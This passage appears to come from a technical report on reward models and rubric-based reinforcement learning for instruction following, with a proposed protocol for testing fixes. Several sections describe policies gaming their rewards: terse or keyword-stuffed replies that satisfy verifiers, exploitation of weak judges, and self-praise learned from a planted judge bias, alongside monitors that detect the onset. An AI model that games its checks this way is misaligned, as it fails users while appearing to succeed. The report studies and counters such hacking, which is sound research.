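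Other benchmarks give a different ranking. In March 2026, Fein and colleagues noted that a Llama-based Skywork model with only 8 billion parameters led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Gemini 3 Flash has since done better on precise instructions in tests by Wen and colleagues. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026), which tests longer responses, found that most of the top models were scalar and that generative models did better only on reasoning.

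To rank eight responses by comparing every pair overall, a general model has to make 28 comparisons, while a scalar model scores each response once. The extra computation is manageable for a benchmark, but much less so in reinforcement learning, where the reward model may have to score millions of responses.

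## Does rewarding checkable requirements make answers worse?

A merged score measures adherence poorly, but it partly reflects everything the raters cared about, including things nobody wrote down. Replacing it with checks on stated requirements removes the reward for those unwritten things. If the checks cover only part of what the user asked for, training can improve that part while making the rest worse.

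### Training on constraints alone

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, argue that most language models have overfitted to IFEval, whose constraints come from only 25 templates. Their benchmark, IFBench, adds 58 new kinds of constraint to 300 real user prompts and uses a program to check each response. One constraint requires two statements for every question in the response. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, met fewer than half of the constraints.

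The researchers also trained models on checkable constraints, using the types from IFEval and 29 others. The reward for each response was a weighted sum of the constraints it met, regardless of whether it did the task. The table shows the effect on Tülu 3 8B, which had already gone through DPO.

| Reward | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
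| Constraints only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |
| Constraints and a reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 | – |

Constraint following improved greatly, but the score on AlpacaEval, which compares whole responses, fell by more than a third. Math scores barely changed, so the model hadn't simply become less capable. Pyatkin and colleagues remark that it had learned to prioritize the constraint over the task. If a user wants a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, models trained this way tend to prioritize the rule about words over the recipe, while many other models do the opposite. When GPT-4.1 rated responses against the prompts with the constraints removed, it gave higher ratings to those written before training. In an extreme case, a user asked how much a flower shop should cut its prices, and also wanted certain keywords and highlighted text. The trained model kept repeating the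 keywords in bold and never calculated the price cut.

The proposed remedy again merges the reward for meeting constraints with a score for general quality. A response that meets at least one constraint gains 1 point of reward if an ordinary reward model scores it above 7, and loses 0.5 otherwise. This recovered most of the loss on AlpacaEval but kept only 4.5 of the 19.1 points gained on IFBench. That run lasted 1,100 steps, and longer training might have kept more of the gain.

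### More constraints met, fewer requests answered

Yoon and colleagues found the same conflict in much newer models. They gave frontier models the IFBench requests with and without the added constraints, and had AI judges rate how well each response answered the request. All the models did well on the plain requests, but adding a constraint lowered the ratings, most of all for the models that met constraints most often. DeepSeek V4 Pro's five-number reply and the drop from 9.33 to 2.00 come from this comparison. That reply counts as a success on a leaderboard that reports only constraint satisfaction.

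The pattern across models could have causes other than training. OLMo 3, an open model family, allows a closer comparison because its developers released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiers. In all three matched pairs, the later checkpoint met more constraints but answered requests less well. That training also covered other tasks, so Yoon and colleagues ran their own experiment with constraint rewards alone. They trained two Qwen3 models, each with and without step-by-step thinking, and Tülu 3 8B. Average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while response quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale from 1 to 10.

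"Quality" here mainly means answering the request, so the verifier reward improved one part of adherence and damaged another. The judge's instructions also mention depth and creativity, so the ratings probably reflect some generic quality too, and responses may lose points for being short.

Some loss may also be unavoidable because a strict constraint can rule out the best answer, but that can't explain all of it. One user asked what a Python function does and banned any word from appearing more than five times. Before training, the model gave a correct three-sentence explanation that met the constraint and scored 7. After training, it replied "config", which also met the constraint but scored 1. Across all five settings, quality fell by an average of 1.26 points even where the response had met the constraints before training, and by 2.05 where only the trained model met them. Quality fell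 most for constraints on individual words, which had been the hardest for the models to meet, and those responses also became much shorter.

### The term the verifier leaves out

Bayes' rule shows what a constraint-only reward is missing. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the constraints and $y$ a response. For a fixed request and fixed constraints, the probability of a response is proportional to a product of two factors:

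$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\; p(c\mid x,y)\times p(y\mid x).$$

The full rule also divides by $p(c\mid x)$, but that is the same for every response. The best response therefore maximizes

$$\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x).$$

The first term measures whether the response meets the constraints, and the second measures how likely the response would be as an answer to the request alone. The verifier checks only the first, so "config" gets the same reward as a full explanation that also meets the constraints. The second term would distinguish them, because hardly anyone answers a question about a function with one word.

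The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model measures how probable a response is under the whole prompt, including the constraints, so it doesn't fill this gap.

Yoon and colleagues tried adding the missing probability to the reward with Qwen3-1.7B, and the policy learned to write highly predictable text. Responses grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, mostly through repetition, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91, lower than with the verifier alone.

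Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), instead aims for a normal range of probability. Before training, the starting model writes one response to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. The program then computes the average log probability per token of each, both times given only the request. Call these values $\ell_0$ and $\ell_1$. Usually $\ell_0$ is lower, because constraints make a response less natural. During training, a new response with value $\ell$ gets one of three rewards:

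- **Below $\ell_0$:** the verifier reward alone. The response may answer the request less well than the starting model did, so it earns no bonus.
- **From $\ell_0$ to $\ell_1$:** the verifier reward plus 0.1, provided the response meets at least one constraint.
- **Above $\ell_1$:** zero, even if the response meets every constraint. Text more predictable than the model's natural answer may just be repetitive.

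In an invented example, $\ell_0=-1.8$, $\ell_1=-1.2$, and three responses all meet the only constraint. A one-word reply at −5 gets a reward of 1, a proper explanation at −1.5 gets 1.1, and a repetitive text at −0.7 gets 0. Even a small bonus can matter because the training algorithm, GRPO, samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all of them meet the constraints, the bonus determines which ones it reinforces. This may be why bonuses from 0.001 to 1 all preserved quality.

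Averaged over the five settings, CALIF raised constraint satisfaction to 34.64 and left quality at 4.59, slightly above where it started. Protecting the request limited the gain in constraint satisfaction to less than half of what the verifier alone achieved. Still, CALIF did better than a milder version of the same training. When the researchers strengthened the drift penalty for Qwen3-1.7B until quality returned to its starting value, constraint satisfaction rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, compared with 28.78 under CALIF. Quality fell to 2.16 without CALIF's lower limit, the same as with the verifier alone, and to 3.51 without its upper limit.

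CALIF also improved on the starting model in 40 of 45 comparisons on three benchmarks whose criteria go beyond what programs can check. Training on the verifier alone did so in 14.

A developer could instead give the bonus to responses that an AI judge rates highly. In tests on two models with two judges each, this produced higher quality than CALIF in three of the four cases but lower constraint satisfaction in all four. It also requires running the judge on every response. CALIF does not, but it depends on the starting model answering requests well. A false answer can be just as probable as a true one, and CALIF cannot distinguish them.

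### Rubrics can miss the same thing

A rubric can cover the request as well as the constraints, which should make this kind of failure less likely. Mahmoud and colleagues tested how much this helps by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with rubrics, using either a weak judge (GPT-4o mini) or a strong one (gpt-oss-120b). A panel of three frontier models then checked the judges' verdicts.

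With the weak judge, much of the apparent progress was false. On medical questions, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made similar mistakes, such as accepting half of a two-part requirement or crediting a claim that the response only implied.

Using a stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. When the panel compared medical responses using the rubric, it preferred the model trained with the strong judge on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

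The judgment without a rubric also combines different qualities into one verdict, so it could reflect the panel's tastes. But a loss of factual correctness is not a matter of taste, and a simple preference for short answers seems unlikely to explain the result, since AI judges more often favor long ones.

The makeup of the rubrics may explain this. Criteria that reward a response for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria that check whether claims are true or that something is absent carried only 8.6%. Training raised satisfaction of the first kind from 27.6% to 42.5%, but the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It's easier to list the facts an answer should mention than all the ways it could mislead or go off topic. Mahmoud and colleagues note that these results are correlations and don't establish the cause.

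### Adding criteria or requiring them together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to how the reward combines the criteria. In a weighted sum, a response that misses the most important requirement can make up the points by meeting others.

The paper trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the response states an emergency referral clearly. When the reward summed the criteria, coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Given only the message "My baby has a fever," the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria.

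The incentive to mention relevant items without discussing them was visible before any training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, adding such a mention raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points.

An invented rubric for the fever question has six equally weighted criteria. Four cover urgency: asking the baby's age, giving a temperature threshold, listing warning signs and saying when to seek urgent care. The other two cover home care: fluids and light clothing. A short answer meets only the four urgency criteria, while a long answer meets all but the one on when to seek urgent care.

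| How the reward combines criteria | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add all six | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Credit each group only if complete | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Add all six, but give zero if the urgent-care criterion fails | 0.67 | 0 |
| Require all six together | 0 | 0 |

Summing the scores ranks the long answer first, even though it leaves out the crucial advice. Grouping the criteria reverses the order, because the long answer loses all credit for urgency. But the group scores are still added, so with five home-care criteria instead of two, the long answer would win again, by 0.56 to 0.44. Requiring an answer to meet every criterion means that meeting some can't make up for missing others, but it gives these two answers the same score.

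Grouping also lowers the reward for adding an isolated fact and raises the reward for completing advice that is nearly complete. In the sum, each criterion is always worth one point out of six. In the urgency group, a criterion earns points only if the other three are also met. If the model meets each of those three independently half the time, meeting the fourth earns an average of $4\times 0.5^3=0.5$ points. If it meets each of them 90% of the time, the average rises to 2.9.

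The real experiment kept the medical criteria word for word and changed how the reward used them.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Criteria added | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Criteria added, with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |

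Grouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while lowering the length limit recovered almost none. ProRubric, the paper's own method, rewrites each group as one description and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care.

A judge that read the whole list and gave one overall score did as well as ProRubric, and so did a version that gave partial credit within each group, so strict joint requirements are not the only way to get this benefit. The first result agrees with the medical results in the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, where, after adjustment for length, an overall grade also beat a sum. These results support part of the case for a single score, which is that a judge given the criteria may weigh them better than a fixed sum does.

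Every method in the table still left the model's answers far less appropriate than before training, so aggregation explains only part of the decline. The change also depended on the subject. With summed criteria, appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue but rose by 16.0 in writing. A language model scored appropriateness in all of these tests, and in a separate check it agreed with physicians slightly less often than physicians agreed with one another.

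For explicit constraints, requiring a response to meet all of them makes more obvious sense, because a user who sets four conditions usually wants all four. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on rubrics for complex instructions and compared reward designs. Models scored 58.1 when rewarded only for meeting every criterion, 53.6 when rewarded for the share of criteria met, and 55.7 with a mixture of the two. The benchmark also counts a response as correct only if it meets every criterion, which favors the first design.

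The drawback is a weaker training signal. *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) notes that both the all-or-nothing reward and the share of constraints met have problems in reinforcement learning. In the medical experiment, merging all the criteria into one group gave every response to a prompt the same reward about two-thirds of the time, and GRPO can't learn from responses with identical rewards.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a compromise like the third row of the fever table. It adds up the criteria but sets the reward to zero if the response fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two or more. Optional criteria refine the ranking of the responses that pass this check. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) instead models the dependencies between criteria as a graph, so that a response gets less credit for a step whose prerequisite it missed. Both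 approaches require a person or a model to identify the essential criteria or the dependencies correctly.

Even with equal weights, the criteria on which a judge's scores differ most count for more. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* found that limiting how far any one criterion can separate two responses corrected this better than rescaling the scores so that meeting any criterion adds the same amount. Rescaling with the true labels reduced the share of response groups that a Mistral 7B judge ranked perfectly from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because rescaling a weak signal also magnifies its noise.

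### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, it's hard to tell whether a policy is exploiting a judge or improving in a way the judge correctly rewards. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, get around this by planting a known bias. Their reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b,$$

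where $J_{\text{clean}}$ is a judge's ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if the response contains a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were certain words, a particular format, a blessing, or praise of the response itself. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B separately with each feature, on the instruction data from VerIF and on medical conversations.

The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of the eight runs. On the instruction data, training with the clean judge raised the strict IFBench score from 31.7 to 33.3, while adding a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 23.7. The rubric part of the reward was the same in both runs, so the bonus must have caused the difference. The ranking was reversed on Arena-Hard, where the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5.

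On the instruction data, the bias toward the favored words took hold at around step 116, while the bias toward self-praise took until around step 478. Features that already tended to occur in good responses spread sooner, probably because training reinforced them along with real improvements. The surface features that look most natural are therefore the hardest to catch early.

Wang and colleagues also built an AI agent that searches training logs for the point where exploitation begins. It has access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and total scores, but not the planted bias. Its best version found the onset in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each training step separately missed the onset in three of the six runs.

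Mahmoud and colleagues offer a cheaper warning sign that needs no outside judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its context, then measure how much less probable those responses are without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's requirements without being shown them. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores. The training reward kept rising, so it gave no such warning. Developers could use the gap to decide when to stop training, but it can't reveal a requirement missing from the rubric.

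### Rubric dropout

A fixed rubric rewards the same shortcuts at every training step. If "well organized" appears in thousands of rubrics, a policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary can earn those points regardless of the question. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes such shortcuts less reliable by leaving out a random part of each rubric at each step. It scores all responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

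On average, dropout leaves the relative importance of the criteria unchanged. Its effect comes from added noise, which is greatest for responses that depend on a single criterion. Suppose a response leads its group by 1 point because of one criterion. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being left out, the lead is either 0 or 1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. If the same lead comes from ten criteria worth 0.1 each, the average is still 0.5 but the standard deviation falls to 0.16. Improvements across many criteria therefore give a steadier signal than tricks that satisfy only one. Yang and colleagues offer this explanation as intuition and don't claim to have established the mechanism.

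They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade responses to separate benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, Sonnet's medical score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o mini's score rose to 72%. The table shows Sonnet's scores.

| Training | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
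|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% left out | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% left out | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout mostly slowed the decline after the peak. A developer who used the stronger judge and stopped training at the peak would do nearly as well without dropout, so it is useful mainly when nobody can tell that a run has peaked. Even with half the criteria left out, the science score fell 16 points from its peak. Each condition had only one run.

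Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout, since one copy can remain when the other is dropped. At a 50% dropout rate, two copies dropped independently are both absent only a quarter of the time. Dropping similar criteria as a block raises this to half, and it improved results at every model size. By contrast, giving more weight to the criteria that best distinguished between responses left the medical score late in training at 27.0%, below that of ordinary training, perhaps because it concentrated training pressure on criteria the policy was already exploiting.

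Dropout keeps the average weights the same, so extra advice can still make up for a missed decision. Dropout could also weaken explicit constraints. If the two-sentence limit is missing from half the updates, a five-paragraph explanation of inflation isn't penalized for its length in those updates. Yang and colleagues tested medical and scientific questions, where a rubric has many overlapping criteria. For a prompt with a few strict conditions, a developer could keep those conditions in every update and apply dropout only to the remaining criteria.

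## How to test whether a fix separates the two

The main benchmarks do not show whether a reward model values meeting small constraints above polish. The protocol below has three steps: measure how much adherence and polish each affect the score, check whether each fix has its predicted effect, and see what happens when the score is used to select or train a policy. The crossed design, its regression and the predictions are this report's proposals. They combine published methods, but the protocol as a whole is untested.

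### Step one: cross adherence with polish

The first step extends the earlier test of changing one requirement by also varying how polished the responses are. Each item has two instructions and four responses, with one polished and one unpolished response that follow only the first instruction, and another such pair that follow only the second. The reward model scores every response under both instructions, giving eight scores per item.

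| Response | "Explain inflation in two sentences" | "Explain inflation in at least five sentences" |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences, plain | Obeys | Disobeys |
| Two sentences, polished | Obeys | Disobeys |
| Five sentences, plain | Disobeys | Obeys |
| Five sentences, polished | Disobeys | Obeys |

The two instructions should be as similar as possible, since an unrelated one makes the test too easy. In *CriticHack* (2026), a reward model called Robometer scored recordings of a robot whose task was to open one particular drawer. Changing the instruction to "pick up the cup" lowered average scores to 0.02 or less. But when the instruction named a different drawer, scores rose for recordings in which the robot had opened the original one, and barely changed for the others. The model's scores evidently reflected the kind of task, but not whether the robot had opened the drawer named in the instruction.

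A regression then separates the effects:

$$s=\alpha_x+\beta_A A+\beta_P P+\beta_{AP}\,AP+\gamma\, C+\varepsilon .$$

Here $s$ is the score of one response under one instruction. $A$ is ½ if the response obeys that instruction and −½ if it doesn't, and $P$ is ½ for a polished response and −½ for a plain one. $C$ is ½ for the two-sentence responses and −½ for the five-sentence ones. The intercept $\alpha_x$ has a separate value for each instruction, so it absorbs any prompt offset. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is the residual.

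The coefficients have these meanings:

- $\beta_A$ is the average gain from obeying. It is half the average of the difference $D$ defined earlier, so generic quality cancels in the same way.
- $\beta_P$ is the average gain from polish.
- $\beta_{AP}$ is the gain from obeying among polished responses minus the gain among plain ones. If it is negative, breaking the instruction costs a polished response less.
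- $\gamma$ is the preference for one kind of response, such as short over long, whatever the instruction. It needs a separate value for each type of constraint.

The difference $\beta_A-\beta_P$ is how much higher a plain, obedient response scores, on average, than a polished, disobedient one. The interaction contributes the same amount to both responses, and $\gamma$ cancels across the two instructions. In the constructed example from the first section, $\beta_A$ is 0.6 and $\beta_P$ is 1.2, so the obedient response scores 0.6 lower on average.

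The plain, obedient response can have a positive average lead even when it usually loses. For example, if it leads by 5 points on 20% of items and trails by 0.5 points on the rest, its average lead is 0.6 points, but it wins only 20% of the time. The test should therefore include its win rate as well as its average lead.

### The same design with code

Weon and Kang (2026), in *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, ran a similar experiment with 353 programming problems and a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. Each problem had a correct solution and one with a small bug, and each solution appeared with and without explanatory comments. Unit tests confirmed which solutions worked. A solution with a bug doesn't meet the problem's requirements, so correctness is close to adherence, although the researchers never changed the problem statement.

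Comments raised the score by 0.083 on correct code and 0.154 on buggy code. Correctness raised it by 0.158 without comments and 0.087 with them. In the regression, both main effects are about 0.12 and the interaction is −0.07. The main effects almost cancel when a correct solution without comments is compared with a buggy one that has them, and the model chose the correct solution only 50.7% of the time. When the correct solution had the comments, the model chose it 61.5% of the time.

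The 95% interval around the 50.7% extends about five points in each direction. Halving its width would take about four times as many problems, which gives a rough idea of how large a test needs to be.

### Comparing models with different scales

Reward models use different scales, so testers have to standardize the scores before comparing coefficients. One way is to take the standard deviation of a model's scores for ordinary responses to the same prompt, average it over a set of prompts shared by all the models, and divide that model's scores by the result. This resembles Cohen's d, a difference in means divided by a standard deviation, which Reber and colleagues use to compare reward models. A single standard deviation computed across all prompts would also include prompt offsets.

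A fix can also change the spread of the scores and so change the standardized coefficients. The spread doesn't affect the ratio $\beta_A/\beta_P$ or the win rate of plain responses that follow instructions.

If a judge only chooses between two responses, a logistic regression can predict its choice from their differences in adherence and polish. *Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) uses logistic regression with crossed factors to study how adversarial prompts affect language models. It codes each factor as −1 or 1, so each coefficient is half the difference between the two conditions. It also calculates standard errors by item, because results for the same item tend to be correlated. The eight scores in the crossed design need standard errors calculated the same way.

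### Controls

More than one person should check that each polished version is more polished and still meets the same constraints. When Wen and colleagues had people judge whether responses met their constraints, agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.67 at first and reached 0.87 in a later round of cross-checking. Programs can check limits and keywords more reliably than people can.

If a language model writes the polished versions, it should write the plain ones too. Otherwise the comparison includes any other changes the rewriting makes, a problem that rewriting twice addresses. Testers can also edit in both directions. *RewardExplainer* (2026) adds a property to the lower-scoring response, removes it from the higher-scoring one, and checks whether both scores move as expected.

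The plain and polished versions should have nearly the same length. The test should also include several kinds of polish and estimate a separate coefficient for each, because they can affect scores differently. The model that Weon and Kang tested gave higher scores to code with full documentation but lower scores to code with a single bare comment. When they corrected its scores for length alone, the effect of documentation on correct code grew from 0.08 to 0.62.

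The test needs several paraphrases of each instruction and entire types of constraints that the reward model never saw in training. A model trained on word limits may handle a new word limit well but still fail to penalize a response that uses a banned word.

A scorer that is not given the instruction makes a good final check. It gives each response the same score under both instructions, so its $\beta_A$ must be exactly zero. Any other result means the data or the analysis contains a mistake.

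### Step two: what each fix should change

Testers need to compare each fixed model with one trained from the same base on the same data without the fix. They should also decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as negligible, for example a tenth of $\beta_A$. A wide interval that includes zero doesn't show that polish has no effect. Weon and Kang's correction brought the estimated effects of comments close to zero, but the intervals were wide, so they claim only that the correction reduced the effects.

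An attribute head trained on adherence ratings should have a clearly positive $\beta_A$ and a negligible $\beta_P$. The most important test is to polish a response that breaks the instruction and check whether its adherence score rises. If it does, the head is rewarding polish, which counts against the fix even if the head correctly lowers the score of every response that testers edit to break the instruction.

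Each rubric item should pass a similar test. If an item requires exactly two sentences, a five-sentence response should still fail it after testers improve the tone, vocabulary and factual detail. A two-sentence response should still pass after testers make it dull or add a factual error. A judge that approves everything would pass this second check, so the test also has to include edits that make a compliant response violate the item.

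An instruction-conditioned reward model should reverse its preference when the instruction reverses. For example, a plain two-sentence response should score higher than a polished five-sentence one under a two-sentence limit, and lower under a five-sentence minimum. The second case is easier because the polished response also follows the instruction, so testers should report the two results separately. If the model takes a principle as an extra input, they can keep the prompt fixed and reverse the principle instead.

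Removing a surface feature from a single score should lower $\beta_P$ and leave $\beta_A$ about the same. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred response to neutralize properties such as formatting, verbosity and tone, then measures how much its score lead over the other response changes and how often the winner changes. Neither measure is enough without $\beta_A$, because a model that gave every response the same score would show no change on either.

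Weon and Kang's correction did well by this standard. It predicted the score from features of the comments and subtracted the prediction. The effect of comments fell by about 0.12 on both correct and buggy code, while the effect of correctness changed by less than 0.01. The correct solution without comments then scored higher than the buggy one with comments 58.6% of the time. But when tested on three new styles of comment, the correction overcorrected for one, reduced the effect of another and increased the effect of the third. A test of a debiased score therefore has to include styles that its developers didn't use to fit the correction. It should also include prompts that ask for the feature being corrected for.

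Methods that strengthen the prompt's contribution should raise $\beta_A$ for small constraints as well as for topic. They shouldn't make the score more sensitive to prompt details that don't affect the right answer, such as a user's mistaken suggestion. Training a single score on better comparisons should raise $\beta_A$ relative to $\beta_P$, including on new types of constraints.

### How well benchmark accuracy predicts training results

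Early evidence was mixed on whether benchmark scores predict the results of training. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) introduced a benchmark called PPE and reported a correlation of 0.77 between its scores and performance after training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) concluded from synthetic experiments that accuracy alone may not be enough to predict how the trained policy will perform.

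Results from Malik and colleagues help explain how both can be true. They ran reinforcement learning with 17 reward models, including three deliberately bad ones trained on reversed preferences. Those three scored between 6% and 42% on RewardBench 2 and produced three of the five weakest policies, so the benchmark did identify unusable models. But among the other 14, the correlation between benchmark score and policy performance, calculated from the published scores, is about −0.7. This reflects the mismatch between reward model and policy described earlier, as well as differences in training prompts.

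In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with each of 13 reward models. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the language model's improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. They measured improvement mainly with another reward model, ArmoRM, which has its own biases, but found similar trends when a GPT model judged the responses.

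Part of the reason is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, while training depends on which responses the policy actually writes. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyze, a response's logit (the number that determines its probability) changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big[r(y)-V\big],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the policy's average reward. Suppose a policy writes a polished, disobedient response 20% of the time and a plain, obedient one 1% of the time. Their rewards are 0.3 and 0.5 above average. The reward model ranks them correctly, but the disobedient response's logit grows at a rate of 0.06 and the obedient one's at 0.005. Training can therefore favor the wrong response at first, and may stay there for a long time.

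Shang and colleagues adjusted accuracy so that a wrong ranking doesn't count as an error if the wrongly preferred response still scores below the policy's average, because training is unlikely to make that response more common. The adjusted measure usually predicted results better, but the correlation was still weak. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) notes that accuracy on benchmark responses may also be misleading if the policy's responses are very different.

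For reward models that write out their reasoning, the quality of the reasons may be a better guide than benchmark scores. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B (unrelated to the RRM training method). The two scored within 0.6 points of each other on three benchmarks, but a policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. On HelpSteer3, the reasons didn't match the reference explanation for 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct choices, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's.

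Across the reward models tested, accuracy correlated with training results at only 0.22 to 0.38, depending on the benchmark. The share of cases in which both the choice and the reasons were right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96. These high correlations come from a small group of models, several of which the researchers had trained themselves. Gemini 3 Pro also both prepared the reference explanations and judged whether the reasons matched them. The measure cannot be used on models that return only a score.

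Accuracy within prompts can also mislead developers who use scores to filter data across prompts. *Poolwise* trained matched models with and without a target for each prompt's average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model without the target was slightly more accurate within prompts, at 76.1% against 75.3%. But when each model selected its top 30% of all responses, those chosen by the model without the target had ratings 0.118 points lower on a scale from 0 to 4.

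### Step three: select and train policies

Offline scores can't guarantee that a correction will work, as the theorem by Lamparth and colleagues shows, so the last step is to test the reward model in use. Best-of-n selection, for example with 4, 16 and 64 candidates, should come first because it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. The candidates have to differ in quality. Malik and colleagues generated theirs with a fairly weak model because stronger models gave too many correct answers for the choice of reward model to matter. Short reinforcement learning runs should follow, with at least two starting policies and several strengths of the drift penalty, because a fix that works under light optimization may fail under heavier optimization.

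The test should measure three outcomes separately for the trained policies. Programs or human raters can check whether responses satisfy the constraints. A judge that sees the request without its constraints can rate how well the response fulfills it. A judge that sees only the response can rate its generic quality.

An overall score can rise even when one of these outcomes gets worse. In a training run by Lai and colleagues, a policy's average score on eight benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.7. Its score on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users, rose from 72.8 to 89.2, but its score on the constraint benchmark IFBench fell from 32.0 to 26.9. Rewarding only constraints can instead improve instruction adherence and reduce general quality.

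A test should also report a separate result for each type of constraint. Shang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on prompts with two constraints and gave half a point for each one met. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the policy sometimes learned only that one. Rewarding only responses that met both could teach it both. An average could rise steadily even if the policy never learned the harder constraint.

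Testers can also apply the crossed design to the trained policy by asking for one format and then the other. *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) does this with two ways of marking the final answer to a problem. In one comparison, the interaction was 64 percentage points when the training reward required the requested marker and −7 when it required only a correct answer. Each condition had only one training run.

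The judges should come from different model families than the reward model and the policy, because reward models tend to favor text from the model they were built on. Collecting several judgments per response also helps. In tests by Wen and colleagues, taking the majority of five judgments raised GLM-4.6's agreement with the correct rankings from 0.42 to 0.48. People should still rate a sample, including the responses with the highest rewards, where exploitation of the reward model is most likely to appear.

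A fix passes this step if its policy meets more constraints than the comparison policy and answers requests at least as well, at every strength tested. Generic quality may fall somewhat, because the original reward may have overweighted it. A developer who wants more of it can add it back with a chosen weight.

### Predictions and known failures

| Fix | Prediction | Test | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
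| One score, better comparisons | $\beta_A$ grows relative to $\beta_P$ | Plain, obedient against polished, disobedient responses, with new constraints | A Skywork model trained on 26 million pairs still scored 49% on precise instructions |
| Remove surface features | $\beta_P$ falls and $\beta_A$ doesn't | New styles, and prompts that request the feature | A fixed length penalty lowered factual accuracy |
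| Isolate the prompt's contribution | $\beta_A$ rises for small constraints | Change one requirement, then an irrelevant detail | FLIP detected topic but not precise constraints |
| Attribute head for adherence | $\beta_P$ is negligible | Polish a disobedient response | A head for correctness gave similar scores to right and wrong math and code |
| Rubric | A verdict changes only with its own item | Edit other qualities, then the item itself | Judges gave credit for content that was merely on topic |
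| Instruction-conditioned model | The preference reverses with the instruction | Same two responses, opposite instructions | A judge told to put the instruction first gave near-top scores to refusals |
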